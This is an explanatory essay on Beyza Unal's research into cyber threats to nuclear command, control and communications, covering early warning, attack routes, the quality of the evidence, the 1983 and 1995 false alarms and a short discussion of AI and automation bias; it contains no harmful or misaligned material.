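# Beyza Unal on AI, cyber threats and nuclear command and control

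## Who is Beyza Unal, and how does nuclear command and control work?

Beyza Unal is a security researcher who writes about nuclear weapons, cyberattack and new military technology. She did most of this work at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, where she rose to deputy director of the International Security Programme. Her central claim, developed with her colleague Patricia Lewis, is that nuclear-armed states increasingly depend on digital systems to run their weapons, and that an attacker inside those systems could corrupt the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch. This could lead to an inadvertent launch, meaning one that nobody would have ordered without false information, error or malfunction. In their view, artificial intelligence (AI) may help defend these systems but may also add to the risk.

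In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Unal and Lewis (2018) argue that the old nuclear risks remain and that each new digital component can make them worse, partly because the first designers of nuclear weapons systems worked when computers were primitive and gave little thought to malicious interference. They do not claim that digital technology is the main nuclear danger or that the danger is new.

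Unal worked in the Strategic Analysis Branch of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters in Virginia that plans how the alliance's forces should develop, before becoming a research fellow at Chatham House in London. *Beyza Unal*, an entry in Speakerinnen's directory of women speakers, says that as a research fellow she led projects on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and studied the cybersecurity of civil nuclear power plants. Her later reports treat a nuclear arsenal much as an engineer might treat a power station, as networked equipment that private firms supply and fallible people maintain.

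She had probably been promoted by April 2018, based on the senior title she is given in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2018). An undated Chatham House biography describes her as a senior research fellow specializing in nuclear and cyber policy. By December 2021 she was deputy director, according to *Dr. Beyza Unal*, a profile by the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space. Her documented work with the United Nations in those years was as an outside expert. She advised on the British government's submission to a UN process on threats in space and contributed to a consultation by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs.

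Five publications carry most of the argument, and much of it is joint work:

- 2017: "Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons Systems", with Patricia Lewis, on the points at which an attacker might get into a nuclear weapons system. It is a chapter in *Understanding Nuclear Weapons Risks*, a book from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).
- January 2018: *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, also with Lewis, which extends the chapter into a full account of threats, weaknesses and remedies.
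- 2019: a Chatham House paper on the cybersecurity of the space-based systems on which NATO's forces depend.
- 2020: a paper by Afina, Inverarity and Unal on cyber risks to NATO's nuclear weapon systems and the command links behind them, for officials in the member states.
- March 2022: Unal and Cournoyer (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, on how reasoning, intuition and bias shape nuclear decisions. Chatham House now lists both authors as former staff.

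### From a warning to an order

All five share a concern with nuclear command, control and communications, or C3 (the American abbreviation is NC3). The term covers the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends orders to its nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in the United States, cites an estimate that American NC3 alone includes more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems.

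These systems must get an order through quickly, even during a nuclear attack, and prevent any launch that the proper authority has not ordered. These jobs conflict because the checks that prevent an unauthorized launch can also slow an authorized one. Most of the steps that follow are a compromise between the two.

The first sign of a missile heading for the United States is usually the heat of its exhaust, which satellites detect with infrared sensors. The satellites relay the data to command centres on the ground, where specialized equipment compares the signal with known signs of a launch, such as a strong heat source or a ballistic trajectory (the path of an object coasting after its engines stop). Ground-based radars track the missile and help to tell a warhead from other objects, and radar aircraft can fill gaps in the coverage. The satellites, the radars and the staff who interpret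 their data make up early warning. In the United States, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines their reports.

Saltini and colleagues write that the United States' system raises an alert only when at least two different and independent sensor systems have detected the threat. For example, ground radar or an aircraft must confirm a satellite's detection. Unal and Lewis describe the same rule by its technical name, dual phenomenology. The "phenomena" in this example are heat and reflected radio waves.

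Requiring two kinds of sensor is safer than relying on two satellites of the same design, because the satellites may share a flaw, and a trick of the light that fools one may fool the other. Radar does not depend on heat or light, so the same trick should not affect it. As a made-up example, if each kind of sensor gave a false alarm on one day in a hundred, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same day only once in ten thousand days. That calculation fails if anything can corrupt both reports at once, such as a fault or an intruder in a network that carries them both.

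The second report also takes time to arrive, because a conventional ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, some minutes after the satellite picks up the launch.

Alerts travel over secure channels to places such as the National Military Command Center, where officials compare them with other available sources. If both kinds of sensor still indicate an attack, Unal and Lewis say the next step is a missile threat conference, which brings in senior leaders, the secretary of defense and US Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces. By this stage, software has calculated where each missile is heading and how long it will take to get there, and it can list the available responses with their likely consequences. Human analysts are supposed to verify these outputs, but they have so little time that they must accept many of the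 calculations unchecked.

A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one launched from a submarine close to the coast can arrive much sooner. If the president wants to fire the US land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, detection, confirmation, the conference, the decision and the sending of the order must all fit inside that time. An order to submarines at sea could wait, because an attacker would struggle to find them. The shortage of time therefore comes partly from the choice to keep open the option of launching before impact.

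The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Unal and Lewis describe a two-person National Command Authority of the president and the defense secretary, in which the president has the last word, and Saltini and colleagues call the president's authority to use nuclear weapons exclusive. Unal and Lewis also write that a leader can authorize the use of nuclear weapons only after an assessment of how reliable the data are. This seems a fair account of the procedure, but it limits the president less than it suggests, since no one else in the chain holds a veto. Dual phenomenology filters the information that reaches the president but does not prevent the president from ordering the use of nuclear weapons.

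Once the president decides to use nuclear weapons, crews who may be thousands of miles away have to receive the order and trust that it is genuine. It reaches them as an emergency action message, the format the American military uses to command the release of nuclear weapons. Software can compose the message in moments from prepared elements and attach the authentication that lets a crew confirm its source.

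The weapons themselves also have a safeguard called a permissive action link, which is roughly a coded lock. It keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code, and it lets the authorities change the codes. Unal and Lewis describe it more broadly, as a code management system that also protects the secrecy and authenticity of launch orders. Authentication guards against forged orders, and the lock guards against a thief or a rogue crew acting without orders. Neither helps if a false warning misleads the president into sending a genuine order with the correct codes, and most of Unal's argument concerns this gap.

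### Reaching the missiles, bombers and submarines

The United States keeps its nuclear weapons on land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, known together as the triad, and each needs its own means of communication. In peacetime, much of the traffic can go by landline and satellite. Unal and Lewis consider both relatively robust in normal conditions but warn that satellites may be more vulnerable in a conflict. Emergency action messages can therefore travel by several routes, some of which should survive an attack that destroys the rest. One backup is the E-6B Mercury, a navy aircraft that can take orders from the national leadership and rebroadcast them to forces that have lost contact with the ground.

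Submarines are the hardest to reach, because seawater blocks most radio waves. According to Saltini and colleagues, the United States now uses the Fixed Submarine Broadcast System, a set of powerful very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten sites around the world. They broadcast continuously, and their signals penetrate seawater to a limited depth. In their 2018 paper, Unal and Lewis instead describe an extremely low frequency (ELF) link that the United States uses to contact submerged submarines. They cite a web page from 2004, but their account is out of date because the US Navy shut down its ELF transmitters that year.

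The slip does little harm to the wider argument because both links are one-way. A submerged crew can receive an order but cannot use the same link to ask whether it is genuine. To reply, the submarine has to surface or come shallow enough to put up an antenna, and transmitting may give away its position. Unal and Lewis report that the US Navy nonetheless requires a submarine to surface and validate a launch order that comes at an unexpected time. The navy has accepted some delay and some danger to the vessel in exchange for a check on a false order.

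### How far the American case carries

Nearly all of this concerns the United States. Unal and Lewis acknowledge that they rely mainly on American information because that is what is available, and they suggest a future study of all the nuclear-armed states. Saltini and colleagues briefly compare other countries' systems. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast system from the Cold War under a single decision-maker. China's is much simpler, and its engineers can install modern technology without fitting it around old hardware. India and Pakistan both place nuclear decisions under a collective body led by the prime minister, and they keep their command hubs close to the political centre. This allows tight control but leaves fewer backups if an attack or a fault disables a hub.

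The Soviet Union had a reserve command system called Perimeter, which many believed could respond to a nuclear strike automatically. Unal and Lewis cite a retired colonel of the Russian missile forces who said that it was never fully automated and that a crew still had to carry out the launch order. They treat how much automation Russia has today as an open question. Unal's general point should apply to any state that relies on digital sensors and links, but the United States is the only one for which outsiders can describe in reasonable detail how many checks stand between a false alarm and a launch order.

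The quality of these systems matters even when there is no alarm, because it affects strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to race for new weapons. A government can wait and see if it trusts its early warning and expects its orders to get through after an attack. If it suspects that an opponent can blind its satellites or cut off its submarines, it has a reason to act sooner in a crisis and to build more weapons beforehand. Unal and Lewis warn that modernization which depends on new military capabilities or more automation will disturb stability and create the conditions for escalation and an arms race.

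They assert this more than they demonstrate it, and modernization can also have the opposite effect. Saltini and colleagues point out that ageing parts need replacing because a failure would weaken deterrence. They are more worried about what specialists call entanglement. Most American C3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an opponent who jams a satellite to hamper troops in a conventional war may also disrupt the nuclear warning network, and officials in Washington would have to guess whether that was intended.

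## How could a cyberattack affect a decision to use nuclear weapons?

Unal and Lewis describe two ways this could happen. An intruder could supply false information that leads to an inadvertent launch. A government could also come to suspect an intruder and lose confidence that its warnings, orders and weapons will work, which weakens its deterrent and may make its leaders more nervous in a crisis. This doubt can arise without any attack, whereas deceiving a government with false data requires a successful and very difficult one.

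### What an attacker could reach

In their 2017 chapter, Unal and Lewis listed 13 areas of a nuclear weapons system that might be open to cyberattack, and they repeated the list in the 2018 paper. It can be sorted by what each area does:

- **Carrying orders and reports:** the links between command centres, between allied command centres, and from command stations to missiles and their launch platforms, plus the telemetry (technical readings) that missiles send back.
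- **Aiming:** targeting information that crews load before launch, live targeting information from satellites and from ground stations, weather readings, and the position of a launch platform such as a submarine.
- **Interpreting intelligence:** the centres that gather and analyse it.
- **Building and supporting the weapons:** computer technology in transport, in laboratories and assembly plants, and in robotic systems.

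Only some items on the list affect the decision to launch. Corrupt weather data might send a missile off course, but it would not persuade a president that an attack was under way. Early warning matters most to that decision, but it isn't listed as a separate item, and Unal and Lewis discuss it separately. They think an attacker could manipulate large ground radars by cyber means, and that satellites are more exposed because of the data they transmit.

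They distinguish three techniques. Data manipulation alters the information that a weapons system or its operators receive. Jamming blocks a channel, for example by flooding it with traffic. Spoofing creates false information that seems to come from a legitimate source. For example, jamming would block a radar station's reports to a command centre, manipulation might turn a real report of one missile into a report of twenty, and spoofing could produce a report of missiles that do not exist.

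Unal (2019) points out in *Cybersecurity of NATO's Space-based Strategic Assets* that altered data are much harder to detect than missing data. A commander whose screen goes blank at least knows that something is wrong. Deceiving sensors is an old practice; the United States spoofed Soviet air-defence radars in Cuba in the early 1960s. Unal and Lewis argue that digital spoofing adds to the uncertainty that older methods already created.

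### The ways in

Private companies do much of the work of developing and managing nuclear weapons systems in the United States and Britain, so an attacker could compromise a weapon through these companies long before it enters service. Someone could tamper with a computer chip during design or production so that it fails, corrupts data, or leaks data while appearing to work normally. Software companies often keep a "backdoor", a hidden means of access for fixing faults, which an attacker who discovers it can also use. Unal and Lewis note that hackers breached two large American defence contractors, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman, in 2010 and attacked a third, Lockheed Martin, in 2011. The public record probably understates the problem, since a company that admits a breach risks lawsuits and a fall in its share price.

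Official audits show that some of the weaknesses are ordinary. *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems* (Afina, Inverarity and Unal, 2020) describes two 2018 audits by the Pentagon's inspector general. One covered seven contractors working on missile defence and found weak passwords, poor protection of removable storage, and inconsistent use of multifactor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity). The other found a vulnerability that officials had detected in 1990 and still not fixed. The networks held technical information on missile defence, which is only distantly related to launch orders.

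Afina and colleagues write that networks that start out isolated rarely stay isolated throughout their working lives. Many people once assumed that an air gap, the separation of a system from outside networks, would keep intruders out of the most sensitive equipment. A submerged submarine is about as isolated as a computer system can be, but it has to come into port for maintenance, where crews connect test equipment and install updates.

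The best-known example of malware crossing an air gap is Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and, according to Unal and Lewis, arrived on a thumb drive. They also cite a 2016 experiment in which researchers at Ben-Gurion University extracted data from an isolated computer through the sound of its cooling fans. This method required the computer to be running the researchers' malware already.

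Unal and Lewis conclude that states should stop relying on air gaps. Air gaps may still be useful, however. *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimates that Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars and treats the air gap as a way to raise an attacker's costs. Afina and colleagues add that an infected drive does not necessarily compromise a system, because other barriers may stop the infection.

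An insider can get past many of these barriers. In a short magazine article, *Cyber Armageddon*, Unal (2018) describes how someone working in a weapons complex could plant malware that lies dormant for months or years. Most staff who let an intruder in would do so by accident, and Unal and Lewis consider poorly trained people easy targets.

### From false data to a launch

Dual phenomenology, the requirement that two different types of sensor confirm an attack, is the main defence against a false warning. It fails if an intruder can corrupt both sensors' reports at once.

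Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each give a false alarm in one hour out of every 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong in the same hour about once every million hours, or 114 years. Now suppose both reports travel over one shared link, and an intruder corrupts it in one hour out of every 10,000, making both reports show the same nonexistent attack. Joint errors will now occur about once every 10,000 hours, or roughly every 14 months. The intruder has made them about 100 times more likely without making either sensor less reliable.

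Better sensors would hardly help. If each one erred ten times less often, accidental joint errors would fall to one in 100 million hours, but the total rate would stay at about one in 10,000 hours because nearly all joint errors come from the link. The example also understates the danger, because faults occur at random, whereas an intruder can wait for a crisis, when a false warning is most believable.

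Unal and Lewis do not identify such a link in the American system, and its designers may have kept the two paths apart. They argue more generally that interference with communications could lead decision-makers to issue an order without enough information, and that an intrusion at a few key points would at least damage confidence in dual phenomenology.

A false alarm would cause a launch only if several other things also happened. The intruder would have to make the two reports agree on the time, place and path of the missiles. Analysts would have to miss the deception, and no other intelligence could contradict it. The president would then have to decide to fire before the supposed warheads landed, since waiting would expose the deception. Unal and Lewis do not work through these steps, so they show that an inadvertent launch is conceivable but not how likely it is. Their argument is strongest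 when there is the least time to check the alarm.

False data could also hide a real attack. Afina and colleagues note that a cyberattack on early-warning satellites might delay or prevent the detection of a missile. Unal and Lewis mention a third possibility, in which North Korea compromises the integrity of an American emergency action message. An intruder forging a launch order would also have to defeat its authentication, which seems much harder than misleading the people who issue real orders.

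### What doubt can do

According to Unal and Lewis, a state in peacetime could plant malware that activates only under certain conditions, such as the arrival of a launch order. The victim might not find it for years, if ever. Even a government that has searched its systems and found no malware cannot be sure they are clean.

This matters because nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that doubts it has this ability has the reasons already described to build more weapons and to act sooner in a crisis. CSIS adds that rivals might see the build-up as aggression. Allies that rely on the government for protection would also have reason to worry.

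Unal and Lewis also describe an opposite danger. If one state has secretly disabled another's weapons, the attacker expects no retaliation while the victim still believes it can retaliate. Both may then take risks they would otherwise avoid. So an intrusion may cause either panic or overconfidence, depending on whether the victim suspects it. Which is worse depends on what each government believes, and outsiders know very little about that.

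Afina and colleagues say that cyberattacks alone may not make deterrence less stable, and that leaders can choose not to escalate. This is a useful correction to the 2018 paper, which moves rather quickly from lost confidence to escalation. They also warn against both false confidence and "false stress", in which a government exaggerates the threat and may overspend or make policy out of fear.

The best example of such doubt comes from an equipment failure. On 23 October 2010, the United States reportedly lost communication with 50 of its Minuteman III missiles, and screens in the underground control centres of a Wyoming air base showed the launch sites as down. According to Afina and colleagues, investigators traced the failure to hardware, reportedly a circuit card dislodged by vibration and heat. Had this happened in a tense period rather than a calm one, officials might have mistaken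 the fault for the start of an attack unless they could establish the cause quickly.

### Why NATO's borrowed satellites widen the problem

An alliance offers attackers more points of entry than a single state does, and it controls fewer of them. Unal explains in the 2019 paper that NATO owns ground stations and terminals but no satellites. It asks its members for communications, images, weather reports and other data, and each member decides what to provide. Commercial operators supply some of the capacity.

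Each connection between networks with different owners is a possible weakness, because the owners protect their networks to different standards and people often have to set up the connection by hand. The terminals that give access to a satellite usually lack authentication, since a login might slow down operations. NATO cannot order repairs on its own, because changes to a member's satellites need that member's consent.

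Services that look separate may depend on the same technology. Unal lists six capabilities that NATO draws from space: navigation and timing, surveillance, missile defence, communications, tracking of objects in orbit, and environmental monitoring. Most communications equipment for command and control also needs timing signals from GPS, the American satellite navigation system, so an attacker who corrupted the timing might disrupt several capabilities at once. Unal notes that common technical standards, which help NATO members work together, also spread any remaining weakness across the alliance.

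Much of the 2019 paper concerns conventional operations, but it bears on nuclear decisions because satellites provide the first warning of a missile launch, and because commanders can use the same satellite images for conventional and nuclear forces. Afina and colleagues discuss nuclear weapons more directly. When they were writing, the United States and Britain provided NATO's nuclear forces, and five other members hosted an estimated 150 American bombs. NATO's nuclear command system is therefore tied to the American one, and a host country's own servers may be vulnerable even if the equipment deployed there is secure.

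Afina and colleagues also explain why an attack would be so difficult. The attacker would have to map the command system, learn how its parts depend on one another, find entry points, disable the backups and build malware that works. The malware would need testing before use, but the system's details are secret. If the defenders changed the configuration, the attacker might have to redo some of this work. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the extent of the threat, and that some of the known incidents may pose no meaningful danger to NATO's systems.

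A later cyberattack supports part of Unal's analysis. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disrupted internet service for tens of thousands of people in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe by attacking KA-SAT, a satellite network run by the company Viasat. Cournoyer (2025), in *Securing the space-based assets of NATO members from cyberattacks*, stresses that the hackers attacked modems on the ground, not the satellite itself. This fits Unal's warning about terminals and commercial networks. Cournoyer says that the attackers wanted to undermine Ukrainian command and control. But the attack cut off communications and did not deceive anyone with false data, so it is better evidence for the danger of lost contact than for that of a false warning.

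NATO has taken space more seriously since Unal's paper. It declared space an operational domain in November 2019 and opened a Space Centre in Germany the following year. In 2021 its members agreed that an attack in space could trigger Article 5, the alliance's commitment to collective defence. Cournoyer also reports work on encryption, additional ground stations and a wider choice of satellite providers.

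NATO still depends on its members' satellites. A surveillance programme it launched in 2023, which 18 members have joined, pools data from their satellites but does not give the alliance any of its own. Cournoyer warns that if the United States reduced its support for NATO, the alliance could lose much of its ability to share intelligence and coordinate operations in space, a political risk that the 2019 paper hardly mentions. In a separate assessment, *Appraising the State of Play of C4ISR Infrastructure within NATO*, Gilli and Gilli also find cyber vulnerabilities, poor compatibility between members' systems, and exposure to Russian disruption of GPS and military data links.

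### How good is the evidence?

Unal and Lewis call the likelihood of attempted attacks on nuclear weapons systems relatively high and increasing. They also say that the probabilities are hard to quantify, and in 2019 Unal called estimates of the probability of a cyberattack "unreliable at best". Both can be true because attempts may be common while successes are rare or unknown. But these statements don't establish that an inadvertent launch has become likely, or how much the risk has grown.

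The 2018 paper also does not rank the threats. Unal and Lewis treat every route of attack equally because they think any of them could compromise an entire system. This is reasonable for a first survey, but less helpful to an official with a limited budget who has to choose between protecting weather data and protecting early warning.

In the magazine article *Cyber Armageddon*, published two months after the paper, Unal wrote that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities". The paper also describes states as the biggest threat, but it discusses criminals, terrorists and lone hackers too. Given what Afina and colleagues say about the work involved, the article seems more accurate, at least for an attack that corrupts a launch decision. A less capable group might still steal data from a contractor or cause enough disruption to create doubt.

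Three of the incidents in the 2018 paper are weaker evidence than they first appear. One is the reported hacking of German-owned Patriot missiles in Turkey in 2015. Unal and Lewis cite no official confirmation, only two technology news articles, one of which has a question as its headline. Patriot is also an air-defence missile without a nuclear warhead. In 2018, Pentagon testers reported cybersecurity shortfalls in an upgraded version of Patriot. This is firmer evidence, but it does not show that anyone hacked the missiles in Turkey.

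The reported American sabotage of North Korean missile tests is more plausible but also unproven. CSIS says the United States has looked for ways to counter these missiles through cyberattacks since at least 2014, but that there is "no concrete evidence" that such attacks caused the failed tests. Unal and Lewis add that investigators found British, American and South Korean parts in the debris of a rocket North Korea launched in 2012. Foreign parts would give a saboteur an opportunity, but their presence does not prove sabotage.

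The paper relies on a single newspaper opinion article by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, for its claim that Minuteman silos are vulnerable. Blair is the source for both the general claim and the statement that an Obama administration report had found weaknesses linked to the silos' internet connections. A reader could easily mistake the two passages for independent confirmation. Blair knew the system well and may have been right.

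The 2019 paper has a similar problem. Israel's Iron Dome system launched interceptors in response to machine-gun fire in March 2018, and Unal presents this as a faulty response by the system. The Israeli army denied any malfunction, according to the headline of the newspaper article Unal cites. Unal does note in a footnote that one of the companies concerned denied an alleged theft of Israeli missile data.

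Governments' own tests provide better support. In a 1997 exercise, the US National Security Agency showed that hackers could get into military telecommunications through commercial software. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon was only beginning to understand how to secure its weapons systems, after concentrating on its networks. Nuclear command probably has similar flaws, but these findings do not establish whether an attacker could use them to mislead a president.

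This evidence, too, is nearly all American, partly because the United States publishes audits of its own weaknesses. The 2018 paper also understates how many cases there are to study. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states could attack any of the other eight, which makes 72 pairs of attacker and defender, not counting attackers without nuclear weapons. Unal and Lewis say there are at least 18 such scenarios, apparently because they count each state once in each role. The error does little harm to their argument, because many of the 72 pairs are remote possibilities, such as a British attack on France.

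## What does AI change in nuclear decisions, and can human judgment be relied on?

AI is a small part of Unal's published work on nuclear weapons. She and her co-authors discuss it in a few paragraphs of both the 2018 and 2022 papers, mainly to argue for keeping people in charge. That argument depends on how well people judge a nuclear alarm, which is the subject of the 2022 paper.

### Unal's statements on AI

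Unal and Lewis wrote in 2018 that AI could improve cybersecurity but might also make nuclear weapons systems more complex and riskier. They warned that governments might delegate decisions to machines that learn from experience instead of following fixed instructions. They also warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it. They applied the idea to machines too, since one program may accept another's false data as readily as an officer would. They thought close monitoring could reduce the bias, but only if both the staff and the algorithms could assess incoming information critically.

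Their main example of nuclear autonomy is a poor one. They describe a Russian unmanned submarine, which the Pentagon called Kanyon, as able to launch ballistic missiles, but Kanyon, now better known as Poseidon, is a very large nuclear-armed torpedo. It is autonomous only in finding its way to a target after someone has decided to fire it.

Unal and Cournoyer, who wrote the 2022 paper with Calum Inverarity and Yasmin Afina, note that a programmer could give warning software the number of missiles to expect in a real first strike, but nobody can list every situation in advance. A system trained in one environment may also fail in another. They consider more automation inevitable and want duty officers to understand the limits of the machines they use.

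Unal now heads the Science and Technology Unit at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). According to Youth4Disarmament's *Youth Leaders Map the Nuclear–AI–Cyber Nexus and Call for Action* (2025), she told a UN webinar in July 2025 that AI, quantum computing and cyber technologies increasingly share infrastructure with nuclear C3, "accelerating each other's impact and magnifying strategic risks". She also warned that quantum computers threaten the encryption that protects launch procedures and early-warning data. UNODA's *United Nations Youth4Disarmament Forum hosts Expert Panel* (2025) reports that she returned to older themes at a panel that October, including outdated equipment, fragile supply chains, and cyber technology that changes faster than anyone can fit new parts to existing weapons systems. Both accounts are brief summaries of talks to young people, and neither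 contains a new argument about AI.

### Borrowed ideas

The 2022 paper takes most of its concepts from other fields. One is the wicked problem, a term Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for a problem whose definition is disputed and whose solutions cannot be conclusively tested. Nuclear policy seems to fit. Someone who believes that nuclear weapons prevent large wars will want to keep the threat credible, while someone who fears an accident will see the weapons themselves as the problem. Each may think the other's remedy makes things worse, and there is no safe way to test who is right.

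Unal and Cournoyer also distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A complicated system may have thousands of parts, but it behaves predictably, so engineers can manage it with analysis and standard procedures. In a complex system, the parts interact in such a way that nobody can predict how the whole will behave from the parts alone. A missile's guidance computer is probably just complicated, but a warning network is complex if it includes software, tired officers and an opponent who reacts to what they do. Such a network can fail in ways nobody has prepared for, even when every component works as designed.

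They take the distinction between bias and noise from psychology. Suppose the right estimate of the chance that an alarm is real is 10%. Five officers who all say 40% share a bias. If they instead say 2%, 5%, 10%, 13% and 20%, their average is right but their judgments are noisy. In many organizations noise partly cancels out over many decisions, but it does not in a nuclear alarm, where the outcome may depend on which officer is on duty.

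They consider two biases most relevant. Confirmation bias is reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, and conformity bias is following authority without question. They also use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

They then apply these ideas to three alarms and look for "critical nodes", points where a different decision or circumstance could have changed the course of the crisis.

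### The Petrov false alarm

Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the commander on duty at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south-west of Moscow for Oko, a Soviet early-warning satellite system. It was a bad time for an alarm because Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs of an American first strike, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month.

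The system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov had to check the warning and report to his superiors. They would report to the general staff, who would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Estimates of the time available for checks range from eight to 15 minutes.

Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites, which agreed with the warning. Poor weather prevented visual confirmation. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and then had to wait to find out whether he was right. According to later assessments, the satellite's infrared sensors had registered reflected sunlight as missile launches.

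People often tell this as a story about instinct, and Petrov did speak of a "funny feeling" in his gut. But he also had good reasons for doubt:

- **The number of missiles.** He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five.
- **Their origin.** All five seemed to come from one base, which also made little sense for a surprise attack.
- **No confirmation.** Neither radar nor telescopes supported the satellites. The lack of radar data meant little at first, since a missile takes some minutes to rise above the horizon, but it meant more as time passed.
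- **The system itself.** The Soviet Union had rushed Oko into service, and historians say that 12 of its satellites had already failed. Petrov, an engineer by background, had spent several weeks debugging its main computer.
- **Too much certainty.** The console gave the warning the highest reliability rating, which the system should not have been able to do in those conditions.

Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, so these reasons had not convinced him that the alarm was false. His choice was still defensible, because five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal. The leadership could probably still have retaliated if he had dismissed a real attack, whereas confirming a false one might have started a war.

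Unal and Cournoyer are not quite consistent about Petrov's state of mind. They first suggest that he may have been unaware of the uncertainty, because System 1 does not keep track of the alternatives it rejects. That is hard to reconcile with the checks he made or with his own estimate of the odds. Their later statement that he used both intuition and logic is more convincing. Nobody can confidently separate the two, because he kept no log that night and nearly all the evidence comes from interviews he gave years later.

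Petrov looks less like the only barrier to war when the critical nodes are considered. The satellites may already have alerted the general staff automatically, though accounts differ. Soviet policy was apparently to launch under attack, which requires more evidence than launching on the first warning. Petrov was also there only by luck, because he was covering for a sick colleague.

### Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket

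In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The exercise included new message formats and long radio silences, and the Soviet Union put some of its forces on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed this and advised his commander not to respond in kind. A presidential advisory board later wrote that he had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Perroots said he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the full scale of the Soviet alert. His restraint may have depended partly on missing information, which complicates the case for giving leaders better information.

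The third alarm came on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch a month earlier, but the information had not reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin reportedly activated his nuclear briefcase, although experts told Unal and Cournoyer in confidence that officials may have staged this the next day. The sensors had detected a real rocket, but people misjudged what it was.

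### Do the cases support the argument?

Unal and Cournoyer criticize earlier research for tracing simple causes and effects, and they recommend that nuclear experts work with mathematical modellers, but they build no model themselves. Their critical nodes are a form of what-if history, and they sometimes make the kind of causal claim they criticize, for example that the Soviet Union would probably not have misread Able Archer if NATO had explained it in advance. In their defence, people may be able to identify causes in a complex system afterwards even if they could not have predicted the result, and a serious model would need data that governments keep secret. Still, "complexity" here is better treated as a way of looking at the cases than as a finding drawn from them.

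Unal and Cournoyer also set aside the debate over whether Able Archer was a near miss, saying it is not pertinent to their analysis. In a 2020 article, "The War Scare that Wasn't", which they cite only in a footnote, the historian Simon Miles denies that it was. But their claim that the exercise raised tensions to a point where either side could easily have been provoked into a nuclear attack depends on whether it was a near miss. Setting the debate aside would be reasonable if they used the case only to show how one side can misread another, since a misreading can be instructive even when war is unlikely.

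All three cases ended well, but three good outcomes are weak evidence that human judgment is reliable. As a hypothetical example, if officers wrongly accepted one false alarm in five, even a system this dangerous would get through three false alarms in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

The paper mentions the Soviet shooting down of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 on 1 September 1983 as background. The airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace because of an autopilot setting. When it crossed paths with an American reconnaissance plane that Soviet radar operators had been tracking, they confused the two aircraft. The fighter pilot who followed the airliner reported its flashing lights, which might have suggested a civilian aircraft, but the controllers on the ground did not reconsider. He received the order to fire, and all 269 people aboard the airliner died.

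This happened less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, in the same country and the same climate of fear. Both times people had to interpret an ambiguous signal quickly. Petrov had specific reasons to distrust his equipment and looked for evidence that it was wrong, whereas the controllers seem to have discounted evidence that they were wrong. Readers would have learned more about when human judgment works from a full comparison of the two cases than from another alarm that ended safely.

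The authors can fairly reply that no one has a nuclear failure to study, and that they themselves call it uncertain whether human judgment will prevent every future catastrophe. A later Chatham House paper on behavioural insights, which drew on 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries, also lists the small number of well-documented, unclassified cases as a main limitation. The authors want people to check machines because both make mistakes, which is a more modest position than claiming that people are reliable. Such checks help only if people and machines tend to make different mistakes.

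Unal and Cournoyer mistakenly write that a chaotic system has no cause-and-effect relationship. In mathematics, the standard chaotic systems are deterministic, so each state completely fixes the next. One such system starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. Starting from 0.200 and from 0.201, the results after three steps are still close, at 0.289 and 0.298, but after nine steps they are 0.96 and 0.45. The process involves no randomness, but a tiny error in the starting value is enough to ruin the forecast.

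They may have meant "chaotic" as in a management framework they cite elsewhere, where a situation is chaotic if nobody can work out causes in time to act. They also cite a 1987 management article to assign logic to the left half of the brain and hunches to the right, a division neuroscientists now consider much too simple. Neither mistake affects the historical cases.

### Where the military uses AI, and why it wants more

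Whether nuclear command already uses AI depends on how AI is defined. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe decades of automation with tools built for particular tasks. Missile warning systems use rule-based AI, which applies fixed rules to identify a launch and its path. Human operators then check the result. A newer tool called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture for NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack.

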